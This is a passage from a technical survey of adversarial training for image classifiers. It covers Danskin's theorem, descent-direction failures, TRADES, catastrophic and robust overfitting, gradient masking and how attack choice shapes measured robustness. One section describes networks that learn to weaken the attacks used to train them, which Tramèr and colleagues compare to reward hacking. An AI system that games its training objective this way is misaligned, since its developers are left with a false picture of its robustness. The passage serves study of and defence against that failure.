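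One problem is that ReLU units and max-pooling units (which keep the largest value in each small patch) put kinks in the loss. Mądry and colleagues argued that the kinks fill a set of measure zero, so training will never land exactly on one. *Optimization and Optimizers for Adversarial Robustness* also sets out a version of the theorem for losses with kinks. But this version requires a regularity condition that even the function −max(0, θ) violates at zero, so a network that subtracts the output of a ReLU may violate it too.

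Another problem is that PGD finds local maxima, whereas Danskin's theorem requires a global maximum. Mądry and colleagues responded by applying the theorem to a smaller part of the ball, S′, in which the local maximum is the highest point. This is valid, but the conclusion covers only S′, which may be a tiny region around the attack. *Adversarial Robustness Against the Union of Multiple Perturbation Models* (2019) concedes that with an inexact inner search the theorem "does not strictly apply", and relies instead on the observation that the method works well in practice.

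### When several attacks tie

The corollary is false even for exact attacks and smooth losses. *Finding Actual Descent Directions For Adversarial Training* (Latorre, Krawczuk and Dadi, 2023) gives a counterexample in which a step against the gradient at an optimal attack raises the robust loss whatever the learning rate.

In a short counterexample from Cevher's slides, the loss is θδ with δ between −1 and 1, so the robust loss is |θ|. At θ = 0 every δ is a maximiser, and the attack might return δ = 1, where the gradient is 1. Following the corollary, we step against this gradient by lowering θ, but this raises |θ|. The original proof used the fact that moving along the gradient raises the robust loss to conclude that moving the opposite way lowers it. That inference is valid for a differentiable function, but |θ| is not differentiable at 0 and increases in both directions.

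In that example, θ = 0 already minimized the robust loss, but an update can raise the robust loss even when improvement is possible. Suppose a model has two parameters, and two perturbations tie for the highest loss. The gradients of the loss with respect to the parameters are a = (1, 0) at the first perturbation and b = (−2, 1) at the second. If the attack returns the first, the update moves the parameters along −a by (−η, 0). To first order, the loss at the first perturbation falls by η, while the loss at the second rises by 2η. The robust loss is the larger of the two, so it rises by 2η, however small η is.

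Using b alone also fails, as does averaging the two gradients. A step of −η times the average lowers the second loss by 1.5η but raises the first by 0.5η. The shortest vector among all the weighted averages of a and b (their convex hull) is 0.7a + 0.3b = (0.1, 0.3), and a step of −η times this vector lowers both losses by 0.1η.

Danskin's Descent Direction (DDi), the remedy of Latorre and colleagues, does this in general. *Extreme Miscalibration and the Illusion of Adversarial Robustness* (2024) describes an algorithm that collects a finite number of adversarial examples, computes the parameter gradient at each, and searches for the weighted combination of these gradients that gives the steepest descent. On CIFAR-10, robustness rose faster early in training with DDi than with PGD, and training was more stable. Those networks used smooth activations instead of ReLUs and omitted batch normalisation,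 a common component that rescales a layer's values by their mean and spread over the batch.

Ordinary PGD training still did better on networks with ReLUs and batch normalisation, which most practical networks have. Latorre and colleagues admit this and write that current theory cannot explain it. Cevher, who worked on the correction, remarks in his slides that the lack of descent does not seem to matter in practice.

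The small case suggests one possible reason. If the algorithm keeps using single gradients, each time from whichever perturbation has the higher loss (the first one when they tie), the robust loss, measured from its starting value in units of η, goes 2, 1, 0, 1, 1, 0, 0, 1, 0, −1. After ten steps it has used a seven times and b three times, the same 0.7 to 0.3 mixture, and has made exactly as much progress as ten steps in the ideal direction. Individual updates go in the wrong direction, but they alternate, and their sum goes in the right one. This requires the attack to find the perturbation with the higher loss at each step.

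Exact ties should be rare at randomly chosen parameters, because the robust loss under Danskin's conditions is differentiable almost everywhere. But training tends to lead towards ties, since pushing down the highest peak eventually brings it level with the next one. Near-ties are certainly common. The 100,000 PGD runs of Mądry and colleagues ended at widely separated points of almost equal loss, and in a talk on the work of Robey and colleagues, their co-author Cevher called optimised perturbations "typically not unique". Near-ties are less of a problem than exact ties, because a small enough learning rate avoids the harm. If the second loss in the example starts a distance c below the first, the step along −a raises the robust loss only when η exceeds c/2.

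### When the attack misses the maximum

Everything so far assumed that the attack finds a true maximiser. If it does not, the update can be useless. *Optimization and Optimizers for Adversarial Robustness* gives an example with one parameter, a single ReLU and a squared loss:

$$\min_\theta \; \max_{-1 \le \delta \le 1} \; \max(\theta\delta,\, 0)^2.$$

At θ = 1, the worst perturbation is δ = 1, where the loss is 1 and its slope in θ is 2, so the update correctly lowers θ. At δ = 0, the slopes in δ and θ are both zero. A gradient search that reaches this point stops there, and the update leaves θ unchanged even though the robust loss is still 1. The same happens at every negative δ, so half of all random starts produce no update.

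An update can also improve the model in the wrong place. The previous section had a one-input example in which FGSM moved to δ = 1 and missed an error at δ = −1. Write its margin with three adjustable parameters:

$$m(\delta) = c - s\,\delta - v\max(0,\,-\delta-0.4), \qquad c = 0.5,\; s = 0.2,\; v = 2.$$

At δ = 1 the hidden unit is inactive, so the gradient for v is zero, and the update raises c and lowers s by equal amounts. This improves the margin at δ = 1, but the margin at δ = −1, which is c + s − 0.6v, stays at exactly −0.5, so the error there remains. In this example, s eventually falls below zero, which reverses the slope at the original image and makes FGSM move to δ = −1, but nothing guarantees such a reversal in a real network.

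### What convergence proofs cover

Mądry and colleagues saw the loss on attacked training images fall steadily during training, and took this as evidence that they were solving the min-max problem. But they measured that loss only on the attacks they found. Several groups have tried to prove results about the training loop itself.

The most general result from optimisation theory is in *What is Local Optimality in Nonconvex-Nonconcave Minimax Optimization?* (2019), which analyses gradient descent on one set of variables combined with approximate maximisation over the other. It assumes that the gradient of the loss changes at a limited rate and that each maximisation comes within a fixed error of the true maximum. Under these assumptions, adding a large enough multiple of the squared length of θ to the robust loss makes it convex. With a suitably small step size, the procedure approaches a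 point where the robust loss is nearly stationary, up to a term that depends on the maximisation error. The proof does not need every step to reduce the robust loss, which fits the zigzag above. However, ReLU networks violate the first assumption, and nobody can check the second for PGD without knowing the true maximum. A stationary point may also have a high robust loss.

The schedule of the two searches matters too, even for linear classifiers, where a formula gives the exact attack. *Nash Equilibria and Pitfalls of Adversarial Training in Adversarial Robustness Games* (Balcan, Pukdee and colleagues, 2022) studied adversarial training in which attacker and defender take turns, each fully optimising against the other's last move. The labels are +1 and −1. Given the label, the input values are independent, and value i has an average of μ_i times the label. The defender minimises a hinge loss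 (zero once the margin reaches 1, rising linearly below that) plus a penalty on large weights.

An input value with |μ_i| ≤ ε is non-robust, because the attacker can move its average across zero. Say μ_i is 0.01 and ε is 0.02. If the classifier gives the value a positive weight, the attack lowers its average for the positive class to −0.01. A classifier fitted to the attacked data then gives it a negative weight, or none. If the weight is negative, the attack raises the average to 0.03, and the next fit makes the weight positive again. Balcan and colleagues proved that with enough such values, and a strong enough penalty on the weights, the classifier never converges.

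They tested this on synthetic data with 2,000 weak, non-robust values and one strong value that agrees with the label 70% of the time. Updating the attack and the classifier in turn produced a classifier with 100% clean accuracy and zero robust accuracy. They then minimised a loss that contained the formula for the worst attack, and both clean and robust accuracy were about 70%. The game also has an equilibrium, where neither side can improve by changing its move alone, and there the classifier puts no weight on the non-robust values.

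Balcan and colleagues varied the number of parameter updates per attack when training a linear classifier on handwritten 0s and 1s. With one update per attack, as in the usual loop, alternating between attacks and updates was about as robust as minimising the formula directly. Robust accuracy dropped by 10% with two updates and by almost 20% with three. They found the one-update result surprising, but it more or less follows from Danskin's theorem. If the attack is exact and recomputed before every update, the gradient with δ held fixed is the gradient of the robust loss, apart from ties. The oscillation comes from continuing to train on outdated attacks.

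The first convergence proofs for neural networks covered very wide networks. *Convergence of Adversarial Training in Overparametrized Neural Networks* (2019) showed that adversarial training reaches a small robust training loss when the activations are smooth, but the width it needs grows exponentially with the number of input values. Zhang, Plevrakis and colleagues (2020), in *Over-parameterized Adversarial Training*, extended the result to ReLU networks and reduced the width and running time to a polynomial. Both proofs take the attack as given and bound the loss on the training set.

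Mianjy and Arora (2023), in *Robustness Guarantees for Adversarially Trained Neural Networks*, analysed the attack as well and bounded the error on new data. Their networks have two layers of any width, of which only the first is trained, and use leaky ReLUs, which shrink negative numbers instead of replacing them with zero. The data must be linearly separable, with every input at least a distance γ from some flat boundary, and the attacker's Euclidean radius ν must be smaller than γ. The number of training updates the proof needs grows in proportion to 1/(γ − ν)². Compared with no attacker, this is about four times as many updates when ν is half of γ, and about a hundred times as many when ν is nine tenths of γ. The proof counts only errors that the attacker can cause by more than a small margin, which can be made as small as desired by choosing the initial weights.

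For the attack, Mianjy and Arora replaced the cross-entropy log(1 + e^(−z)), where z is the margin, with its reflection −log(1 + e^z). Both rise as the margin falls, so with two classes the same perturbation maximises both, but the reflected loss still has a steep slope when the network is confidently correct. In experiments the change made no significant difference to the trained networks. Mianjy and Arora acknowledge that data meeting their separability assumption does not need a neural network, since a linear classifier could handle it. No comparable guarantee here covers a deep network on photographs.

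The outer minimisation is also difficult in practice. *Revisiting Outer Optimization in Adversarial Training* found that the gradients are larger and vary more between batches than in ordinary training, which slows the usual optimiser, and proposed limiting how much each image contributes to the batch average. The network must also be large enough for a low robust loss to exist. When Mądry and colleagues trained their smallest networks on PGD attacks, the networks predicted the same class for every image, although ordinary training had made the same networks accurate. On CIFAR-10, PGD training reduced clean accuracy from 92.7% to 79.4% for their standard network and from 95.2% to 87.3% for one with layers ten times as wide. The wider network was also about two percentage points more accurate under a twenty-step PGD attack.

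### TRADES and other objectives

The min-max objective has no separate term for clean images, so it provides no control over how much clean accuracy is lost. As an early remedy, Goodfellow and his co-authors trained on the average of the clean loss and the loss under FGSM.

In *Theoretically Principled Trade-off between Robustness and Accuracy*, Zhang, Xing and colleagues (2019) derived a different combination, which they called TRADES. They start by splitting the robust error into an exact sum of the *natural error* and the *boundary error*. An image counts towards the natural error if the classifier gets it wrong without any attack, and towards the boundary error if the classifier gets it right but some change in the ball crosses the decision boundary.

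Reducing natural error can increase boundary error. In a toy example, inputs lie between 0 and 1, and the correct label alternates in stripes of width ε. A classifier that follows the stripes has no natural error, but an attacker can always reach the next stripe, so its robust error is 100%. A classifier that always gives the same answer has 50% natural error and no boundary error, so its robust error is only 50%.

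TRADES replaces both errors with surrogates. For two classes, with y equal to +1 or −1 and a single score f(x) whose sign is the prediction, the objective is

$$\min_f \; \mathbb{E}\Big[\, \phi\big(f(x)\,y\big) \;+\; \max_{\|x'-x\| \le \varepsilon} \phi\big(f(x)\,f(x')/\lambda\big) \Big].$$

Here φ is a surrogate loss such as log₂(1 + e^(−z)), which is large when its argument is negative. The first term is the ordinary loss on the clean image. The second compares the scores on the clean and attacked images without using the label. Suppose y = +1, f(x) = 2 and λ = 1. The first term is 0.18. If the worst attack lowers the score to 1, the second term is also 0.18, but if it lowers the score to −1, the second term is 3.07. If the network instead gets the image wrong both before and after the attack, with a score of −2 each time, the second term is 0.03, so the correction has to come from the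 first term.

The parameter λ sets the balance between the two terms. In the stripe example, a very large λ gives the classifier that follows the stripes, and a λ close to zero gives the constant classifier. With more than two classes, the second term measures how far the class probabilities on the attacked image differ from those on the clean image. PGD therefore searches for the largest change in the output instead of the largest loss on the label.

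Zhang and his co-authors proved that, for suitable φ, the robust error exceeds the lowest possible natural error by at most the second term plus a function of the excess clean loss. This limit assumes that the second term is computed with the exact maximum. In training, PGD gives only a lower bound on that term, so the quantity being minimised is no longer guaranteed to be an upper limit on the difference between the two errors.

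TRADES won the 2018 NeurIPS Adversarial Vision Challenge against about 2,000 submissions, and its inventors reported about 57% accuracy under attack, compared with about 47% for earlier defences. Cevher's slides give a closer comparison on CIFAR-10. It includes MART, a relative of TRADES that puts more weight on images that are hard for the network to classify, and training on BETA, the targeted attack from the previous section. All four methods used ten attack steps. The figures are percentages from the best point of each training run.

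| Training method | Clean accuracy | Accuracy under PGD | Accuracy under APGD |
|---|---|---|---|
| PGD | 83.71 | 46.74 | 44.36 |
| TRADES | 81.64 | 47.85 | 43.34 |
| MART | 78.80 | 49.08 | 45.00 |
| BETA | 85.37 | 45.67 | 44.32 |

Under PGD, TRADES and MART appear one to two points more robust than plain adversarial training, but they lose two to five points of clean accuracy. Under the stronger APGD, TRADES is a point worse than plain training, and all four methods are within 1.7 points of each other. In these results, the choice of objective affects clean accuracy much more than it affects robustness.

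Xue, Wang and colleagues (2025) argue in *Conflict-Aware Adversarial Training* that a weighted average of clean and adversarial loss does not give the best available trade-off. When the gradients of the two losses conflict, as in the two-parameter example, updating the model with a fixed average of them can raise one of the losses.

Recent work keeps most of the original method. Gonçalves and colleagues use plain adversarial training, TRADES and MART as base objectives, all with ten-step PGD at ε = 8/255 and a step size of ε/4. They add a small module that rescales the values inside the network, and they add two loss terms to each base objective. With plain adversarial training of a standard CIFAR-10 network, the additions raised accuracy under AutoAttack from 44.28% to 47.28% and lowered clean accuracy from 85.04% to 84.37%.

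## When the model fits the attacks and not the ball

During adversarial training, the loss at the attacks found on the training images usually falls steadily. The aim, however, is a low robust loss on new images, and the difference between the two has two parts:

$$R_{\text{test}} - \hat{L}_{\text{train}} = \big(R_{\text{train}} - \hat{L}_{\text{train}}\big) + \big(R_{\text{test}} - R_{\text{train}}\big).$$

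Here L̂_train is the average loss on the training images at the perturbations the attack found, R_train is the average robust loss on those images, and R_test is the average robust loss on new images. The *search gap*, R_train − L̂_train, comes from perturbations of the training images that the attack missed, and is never negative. The *generalisation gap*, R_test − R_train, comes from images outside the training set, and would remain even if the attack always found the worst perturbation.

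Nobody can compute the robust losses exactly for a large network, but a much stronger attack gives a fair idea of which kind of failure has occurred. If accuracy under this attack collapses on the training images, the model has only learned to withstand the attack it trained on. If accuracy stays high on the training images but drops on test images, the model has failed to generalise.

### Accuracy that rises under attack

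An early sign of trouble was a network that classified attacked images more accurately than clean ones. In *Adversarial Machine Learning at Scale*, Kurakin, Goodfellow and Bengio (2016) used FGSM to adversarially train a large network on ImageNet, a collection of photographs in a thousand classes. The network classified 76.6% of clean test images correctly, and 88.7% of the same images after an FGSM attack with ε = 8 on the 0–255 scale. They called this effect label leaking.

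FGSM uses the correct label to compute its gradient, and the pattern it adds depends on that label in a predictable way. With a linear two-class classifier, for instance, it subtracts ε · sign(w) from every image of one class and adds the same pattern to every image of the other. A network with hidden layers can learn to recognise this kind of pattern and infer the label from it. Kurakin and his co-authors count a label as leaked when the model classifies an image correctly after an attack that uses the true label but incorrectly after one that doesn't. They found leaked labels in the digit classifier that Goodfellow and colleagues had trained in 2014 too, though on only 79 of 10,000 digits at ε = 0.3.

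Their remedy was to attack without using the true label, by taking one step towards the class with the lowest predicted probability. Trained and tested this way, the network scored 77.3% on clean images and 73.4% under attack at ε = 8, so the attack lowered accuracy again. But when the attack took several small steps towards that class, accuracy fell to 3.0%, barely better than the 1.8% for a network with no adversarial training.

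*Cascade Adversarial Machine Learning Regularized with a Unified Embedding* (2017) reports label leaking even with attacks made without the true labels, and offers another explanation for it. For small ε, the gradients at the clean and attacked images were slightly negatively correlated, so a full step along the clean gradient could lower the loss. This can happen without the network recognising any pattern, as long as the loss rises and then falls again before the step ends.

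An example with one input value and ε = 1 shows how training can produce this. Let the margin be

$$m(\delta) = 0.3 - \delta + v\max(0,\,\delta - 0.5).$$

With v = 0, FGSM moves to δ = 1 and finds an error with a margin of −0.7. Raising v is one way to lower the loss there. At v = 4 the margin at δ = 1 is 1.3, higher than the clean margin of 0.3, so FGSM now appears to help the classifier. At δ = 0.5 the hidden unit is inactive, so the margin is −0.2 for any v. PGD with small steps would find this error. Making the original slope shallower could have removed the error everywhere, but raising v also lowers the loss at δ = 1, so that loss alone doesn't show which change was made.

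Tramèr, Kurakin and colleagues (2017), in *Ensemble Adversarial Training*, described the bad solution as a degenerate global minimum. Because a one-step attack depends on the model's parameters θ, a sufficiently flexible network can minimise the loss under that attack either by becoming robust or by distorting its loss surface so that the attack produces harmless perturbations. Tramèr and colleagues compared the second outcome with reward hacking, where an agent scores well on its stated objective through behaviour its designer did not intend.

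Mądry and colleagues found that networks trained on FGSM with a large ball radius ε fitted the FGSM examples but did poorly on clean images and had no resistance to PGD. When ε is small, the loss is often close to linear across the ball, so FGSM finds nearly the same perturbations as PGD and is a reasonable attack to train on.

### Catastrophic overfitting

The failure can also happen suddenly, after many epochs of apparently successful training. Wong, Rice and Kolter (2020), in *Fast is better than free*, named this catastrophic overfitting. Accuracy under PGD drops to zero within an epoch or two, even on the training images. They trained CIFAR-10 networks at ε = 8/255 and tested them with 50 steps of PGD from ten random starts. The figures below are percentages.

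| Training attack | Clean accuracy | Accuracy under PGD |
|---|---|---|
| One step of 8/255 from the original image | 85.18 | 0.00 |
| The same, stopped before the collapse | 71.14 | 38.86 |
| Random start, one step of 8/255 | 85.32 | 44.01 |
| Random start, one step of 10/255 | 83.81 | 46.06 |
| Random start, one step of 16/255 | 86.05 | 0.00 |
| Seven steps of PGD | 82.46 | 50.69 |

The collapsed networks still have normal clean accuracy, so Wong and his co-authors recommend running five steps of PGD on one batch of training images after each epoch and stopping training if accuracy on the attacked images suddenly falls. This check takes little compute, and one batch is enough because the collapse is so complete.

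In *Understanding and Improving Fast Adversarial Training*, Andriushchenko and Flammarion (2020) tracked one such collapse. Around epoch 23, accuracy under PGD fell from 40.1% to 0.0%, while accuracy under FGSM jumped from 43.5% to 86.7%. Until then, the average loss under PGD had never exceeded the loss under FGSM by more than 5%, so FGSM had been nearly as strong an attack as PGD, which takes more computation. Label leaking, where accuracy is higher on attacked images than on clean ones, can accompany the collapse. In an experiment by Robey and colleagues, a network was 75.43% accurate on clean images after FGSM training, 94.22% under FGSM and 1.49% under ten-step PGD.

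To measure what changes inside the ball, Andriushchenko and Flammarion defined gradient alignment as

$$\mathbb{E}_{(x,y),\,\eta}\Big[\cos\big(\nabla_x L(\theta,x,y),\; \nabla_x L(\theta,x+\eta,y)\big)\Big],$$

where η is a uniformly random point in the ball. The cosine is 1 when the two gradients have the same direction and 0 when they are at right angles. If the gradient is constant throughout the ball, the alignment is 1 and FGSM returns the true maximum. At the collapse the alignment dropped sharply, so the gradient at the original image no longer indicated much about the rest of the ball. A deep network is not necessary for this: in a network with one convolutional layer, a single filter (a small pattern detector applied across the image) could make the loss strongly non-linear near an image.

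Researchers disagree about why a random start helps. Wong and his co-authors suggested that it adds variety. FGSM from the original image raises or lowers each value by ε, or leaves it unchanged where the gradient is zero, and a network can become robust to those changes while staying vulnerable to the ones in between. When Wong's team attacked a collapsed network with PGD, the successful perturbations did tend to lie further inside the ball, as in the one-value example above.

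Andriushchenko and Flammarion tested this explanation by running ten-step PGD and pushing every result to a corner of the ball, where each value has moved by exactly ε. Training on the corners gave 50.64% accuracy under PGD, against 50.48% for ordinary PGD training. Variety therefore cannot be essential. They argued that a random start helps by making the final perturbation shorter, which keeps it where the linear approximation is better. For a start η and a step α, followed by clipping, the root-mean-square change per input value is

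$$\sqrt{\tfrac{1}{3}\varepsilon^2 + \tfrac{1}{2}\alpha^2 - \tfrac{\alpha^3}{6\varepsilon}}.$$

At ε = 8/255 and α = 10/255, this is about 7.1/255. At α = 16/255, where the random start failed in the table, it is the full 8/255, because a step of twice the radius always ends at a corner. Andriushchenko and Flammarion then used a plain FGSM step of 7/255 without a random start. With early stopping, it gave 45.35% accuracy under PGD, almost the same as the 45.60% with a random start, while a step of 8/255 gave 36.35%.

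That experiment is persuasive, but its explanation may be incomplete. *Towards Understanding Fast Adversarial Training* (2020) attributes the benefit of a random start to recovery. After a collapse begins, a random start can still find useful attack directions, and training on these restores robustness. In the paper's test, FGSM training had no random start but switched to PGD for a few batches whenever a collapse occurred. The network collapsed and recovered several times, and ended up robust. Random-start training without the PGD batches collapsed permanently after about 15,000 batches. A shorter step may make collapse less likely and a random start may help undo it, so both accounts could be partly right.

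A random start only postpones the problem. In *Prior-Guided Adversarial Initialization for Fast Adversarial Training* (2022), it delayed the collapse from about epoch 20 to epoch 70. Andriushchenko and Flammarion found that it raised the largest workable radius from 6/255 to 9/255, but accuracy was zero again at 10/255. With a shorter step, the network trains on a smaller ball than the one it is supposed to withstand.

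Their own remedy, GradAlign, adds a term to the training objective that rewards gradient alignment. It prevented the collapse at larger radii and brought one-step training close to ten-step PGD. The term directly penalizes the curvature that makes FGSM fail, but it compares gradients only at sampled points, so high measured alignment does not bound the loss across the ball. It also adds computation. Niu, Zhang and colleagues (2022), in *Fast Adversarial Training with Noise Augmentation*, aligned the network's scores instead of its gradients, which worked better and took half the training time. They then found that they could drop the alignment and just add noise to the image.

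Catastrophic overfitting still shapes the design of fast methods. You and Lee (2025) list many later remedies, most of which adapt the step length, choose a better starting point (often a perturbation saved from an earlier epoch) or penalise sharp changes in the loss. Their own quadratic loss is one of these penalties, and in their measurements it made the loss smoother around each image. SORA (2026) uses an adaptive step to address the same failure.

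Single-step training sometimes produces real robustness. Wong and his co-authors trained small MNIST networks at ε = 0.3 and checked them with an exact solver at ε = 0.1. The solver verified 96.8% of the digits for the random-start FGSM network and 96.7% for the PGD network. It could not finish in reasonable time at ε = 0.3, so the results don't establish how robust either network is at the radius used in training.

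### When the gradients mislead the attacker

A collapsed network is easy to expose because PGD still finds its errors. Training does more harm if it also spoils the gradients that PGD relies on, because the network then passes the usual check without being robust. This is called gradient masking, where a model's gradients do not lead attacks to the damaging perturbations that remain.

In *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security*, Athalye, Carlini and Wagner (2018) distinguish masking that a network learns in training from masking that a designer builds into a defence, for example with random transformations of the input. Learned masking can arise without bad intent, because the optimiser lowers the loss at the points the attack returns, and making the attack return poor points is often an easy way to do that.

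Very confident predictions can also mask gradients, as *Evaluating the Robustness of the "Ensemble Everything Everywhere" Defense* (2024) notes. With two classes, the slope of the cross-entropy with respect to the margin z has size 1/(1 + e^z). At a margin of 20 the slope is about 2 × 10⁻⁹, which still works for an attack that uses only the gradient's signs. At a margin of 110 the slope is too small for standard 32-bit arithmetic to represent, so it rounds to zero and an attack on the cross-entropy stops moving. Multiplying every score by a large constant can cause this without changing any prediction in the ball.

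Certain comparisons between attacks can reveal masking, because an attacker with more information or more steps should do at least as well as one with less. *Gradient Masking and the Underestimated Robustness Threats of Differential Privacy* (2021) lists what to expect from a network with useful gradients:

- Attacks with many steps beat attacks with one.
- Attacks that use gradients beat searches that do not.
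- Attacks computed on the network itself beat attacks computed on a similar network and transferred to it.

Tramèr et al. found violations of this pattern in the ImageNet network that Kurakin et al. had trained on one-step attacks. They compared a single gradient step, a random step followed by a gradient step, and two gradient steps, each with a total budget of 16/256. The table gives error rates in percent, so a higher error rate means a stronger attack.

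| Network | One gradient step | Random step, then gradient step | Two gradient steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| No adversarial training | 69.6 | 80.0 | 86.3 |
| Trained on one-step attacks | 26.6 | 64.8 | 58.3 |

Replacing the random step with a gradient step made the attack stronger against the ordinary network but weaker against the adversarially trained one, so the latter's gradient at the original image was a worse guide than a random direction. Transferred attacks pointed to the same problem. Perturbations computed on an undefended network of another design produced a 36.3% error rate on the adversarially trained network, ten points higher than a single step along its own gradient did.

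The network had learned to produce weak attacks, as well as to resist the ones it saw. A one-step attack now reached only 7% of the loss that an iterative attack found, down from 19%, and perturbations computed on the trained network were less effective against other networks. Small gradients don't explain this, because their average length was 0.17, compared with 0.10 for the ordinary network.

Their remedy, ensemble adversarial training, takes some of the perturbations from other networks whose parameters stay fixed. The network being trained cannot weaken these attacks by changing its own gradients. When more of these networks were used, the loss from the one-step attack rose to 18% of the loss from the iterative attack, and the worst error rate under transferred attacks fell from 40.8% to 33.4%. Iterative attacks on the network itself still succeeded about as often as before, so the method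 removed much of the masking but did not make the network robust to an attacker who has its parameters.

Adding randomness to the training attack did not by itself stop the model from overfitting to that attack. Tramèr's group trained an MNIST network against an attack that takes a random step and then a gradient step. The network reached over 90% accuracy under that attack but only 18.0% under 20-step PGD.

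Plotting the loss around an image can also help reveal gradient masking. *Ensemble Everything Everywhere*'s evaluators found a surface full of narrow spikes, where gradient search was unlikely to succeed, and holding the defence's random choices constant made it much smoother. But a defence can pass such tests and still mask its gradients. *Gradient Obfuscation Checklist Test Gives a False Sense of Security* (Popovic, Paudel and colleagues, 2022) constructed a defence that passed a popular checklist of five warning signs, although its apparent robustness came mainly from obfuscated gradients. The signs are therefore useful for finding faulty evaluations, but their absence is only weak evidence that an evaluation is correct.

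### Robust overfitting

Training on a strong attack keeps the search gap smaller, but the generalisation gap can still grow. In *Overfitting in adversarially robust deep learning*, Rice, Wong and Kolter (2020) tracked the loss under attack on training and test images during adversarial training. After a certain point, the training loss kept falling substantially while the test loss rose, which they called robust overfitting. This surprised people because deep networks trained on clean images can usually reach near-zero training error without losing much test accuracy.

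The size of the effect depends on the learning rate schedule. Typically, accuracy under attack on test images jumps when the learning rate first drops, then declines for the rest of training. Stopping near the peak is a simple remedy. Rice and colleagues found that early stopping reduced the error under attack from 31.1% to 28.4% for a CIFAR-10 network trained against ℓ2 attacks of radius 128/255. Plain PGD training with early stopping could match the best methods then available, so some of the progress credited to newer algorithms may have come from comparing them with an overtrained baseline.

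Early stopping for robust overfitting requires held-out images, because performance on the training images keeps improving throughout. Catastrophic overfitting can be detected with just a batch of training images.

*Generating Less Certain Adversarial Examples Improves Robust Generalization* (Zhang, Backes and Zhang, 2023) attributes robust overfitting to overconfidence, one of several competing explanations. Zhang, Backes and Zhang compared the final network with the best earlier checkpoint. The final network assigned attacked training images almost entirely to their correct classes, while the earlier one was less certain and behaved more similarly on training and test images. On this view, attacks on training images become too easy late in training to prepare the network for the harder attacks on test images. Their method adjusts the weights to reduce the spread of the network's scores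 before generating each attack, and it lessened robust overfitting on several image sets. This supports the explanation, though lower confidence could also be a by-product of better generalisation.

Another explanation is based on how sensitive the loss is to small changes in the weights. If a tiny change to θ raises the loss a lot, the network is at a sharp minimum, and sharp minima often generalise worse than flat ones. Liu, Salzmann and colleagues (2020) found in *On the Loss Landscape of Adversarial Training* that a larger ε led to sharper minima. One reason is that a slight change in the weights can move the worst perturbation to a distant part of the ball, which abruptly changes the gradient for θ. Adversarial weight perturbation is a training method that adversarially perturbs the weights as well as the images to find flatter minima. The link between flatness and generalisation is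 contested even for ordinary training, because rescaling the layers of a ReLU network can make a minimum sharper without changing the network's outputs.

Robey and colleagues make the strongest claim, that robust overfitting is an artefact of using attacks that maximise the wrong objective. They trained networks on PGD, which maximises cross-entropy, and on BETA, which maximises the lead of a wrong class over the correct one. Under ten-step PGD, the PGD-trained network's accuracy fell from 46.74% at its best checkpoint to 39.90% at the end of training, whereas that of the network trained on ten-step BETA went from 45.67% to 45.39%. Since every attack gives only an upper limit on robust accuracy, it is fairer to compare the networks by their lowest accuracy across the paper's five test attacks.

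| Training method | Best checkpoint (%) | Final checkpoint (%) | Drop |
|---|---|---|---|
| PGD | 43.64 | 39.45 | 4.19 |
| TRADES | 43.34 | 40.97 | 2.37 |
| MART | 44.81 | 41.12 | 3.69 |
| BETA | 44.32 | 44.12 | 0.20 |

BETA seems to remove the decline in this experiment, though it is less clear what this implies about the cause. Maximising cross-entropy can miss errors, but that fault in the search does not by itself explain why test accuracy should peak and then fall. Reducing overconfidence also lessens the decline while keeping cross-entropy, so the choice of attack objective is probably not the only cause. The practical gain is mostly convenience, since BETA is about as robust as the other methods when early stopping is used.

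More data directly addresses the generalisation gap because the training set then covers more of the variation among images. Liu and colleagues note that a large enough network can reduce its adversarial training error to almost zero, and that additional training data narrows the gap to test error. One of the networks Robey and colleagues attacked, from a 2021 project on training with generated images, kept 66.11% accuracy under AutoAttack. That network was also far larger than those in the table, so the difference cannot be attributed to data alone.

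In *GRAPE* (2026), Ye, Zhou and colleagues still listed robust overfitting among the open challenges of adversarial training. They start with a smaller network and add hidden capacity during training, because they think a network that has all its parameters from the start may settle early on an inefficient way of fitting the attacks. Accuracy under 20-step PGD on CIFAR-10 rose from 51.70% to 56.94%. A version that grew into the same architecture as the baseline reached 56.52%, so the final shape of the network explains little of the gain. But both versions also smooth the loss over the weights, so the comparison with plain adversarial training does not isolate the effect of growing the network.

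## Measuring robustness by attack

The attacked accuracy of a trained network depends on which attacks the evaluator runs. If there are several, an image counts as correct only if the network classifies it correctly under all of them, so adding an attack can lower attacked accuracy but never raise it. A score of 46% means only that a particular list of attacks, with particular numbers of steps and starts, failed on 46% of the images.

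### The same network under stronger attacks

Mądry and colleagues trained an MNIST network on 40-step PGD at ε = 0.3 and reported how much its measured robustness depends on the choice of attack.

| Attack | Steps | Starts | Accuracy (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | – | 98.8 |
| FGSM | 1 | 1 | 95.6 |
| PGD | 40 | 1 | 93.2 |
| PGD | 100 | 1 | 91.8 |
| PGD | 40 | 20 | 90.4 |
| PGD | 100 | 20 | 89.3 |

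The last attack takes 2,000 gradient steps per digit, fifty times as many as the training attack, and makes the model misclassify 390 more of the 10,000 test digits.

On their CIFAR-10 network, accuracy was 50.0% under a seven-step PGD attack, 45.8% under a twenty-step PGD attack, and 46.8% under a thirty-step attack on a margin-based loss. The two longer attacks may have broken different images, so counting an image as wrong if either attack broke it might have given an accuracy below 45.8%.

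The attacker's knowledge of the network matters even more than the number of steps. Accuracy was 64.2% on seven-step perturbations from a separately trained copy of the network and 86.0% on those from an undefended copy, close to the clean accuracy of 87.3%. Someone who ran only the last test would have concluded that the network was almost fully robust.

In 2017 Mądry's group also released one network for each dataset and invited others to break them. (The released networks seem to come from different training runs than those in the paper, since their scores differ slightly.) On the *MNIST challenge* (2017) leaderboard, the network kept 92.52% accuracy against 100-step PGD with one start and 89.62% with 50 restarts. Over the next four years, twelve stronger attacks brought this down to 88.00%. The restarts broke 290 more digits than the single start, and the later attacks broke another 162.

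The CIFAR-10 network lost somewhat less. The *CIFAR10 challenge* (2017) page lists its accuracy as 47.04% under 20-step PGD, 45.21% with ten restarts and 44.71% under the best attack submitted by August 2018. The standard test suite, AutoAttack, later lowered this to 44.04%. So 20-step PGD had overstated robust accuracy by at least three percentage points, and no later attack has lowered the figure much further. An attack from *There are No Bit Parts for Sign Bits in Black-Box Attacks* (2019), which queries the network without access to its gradients, left accuracy at 47.16%. This is slightly weaker than PGD, as one would expect if the network's gradients are a useful guide.

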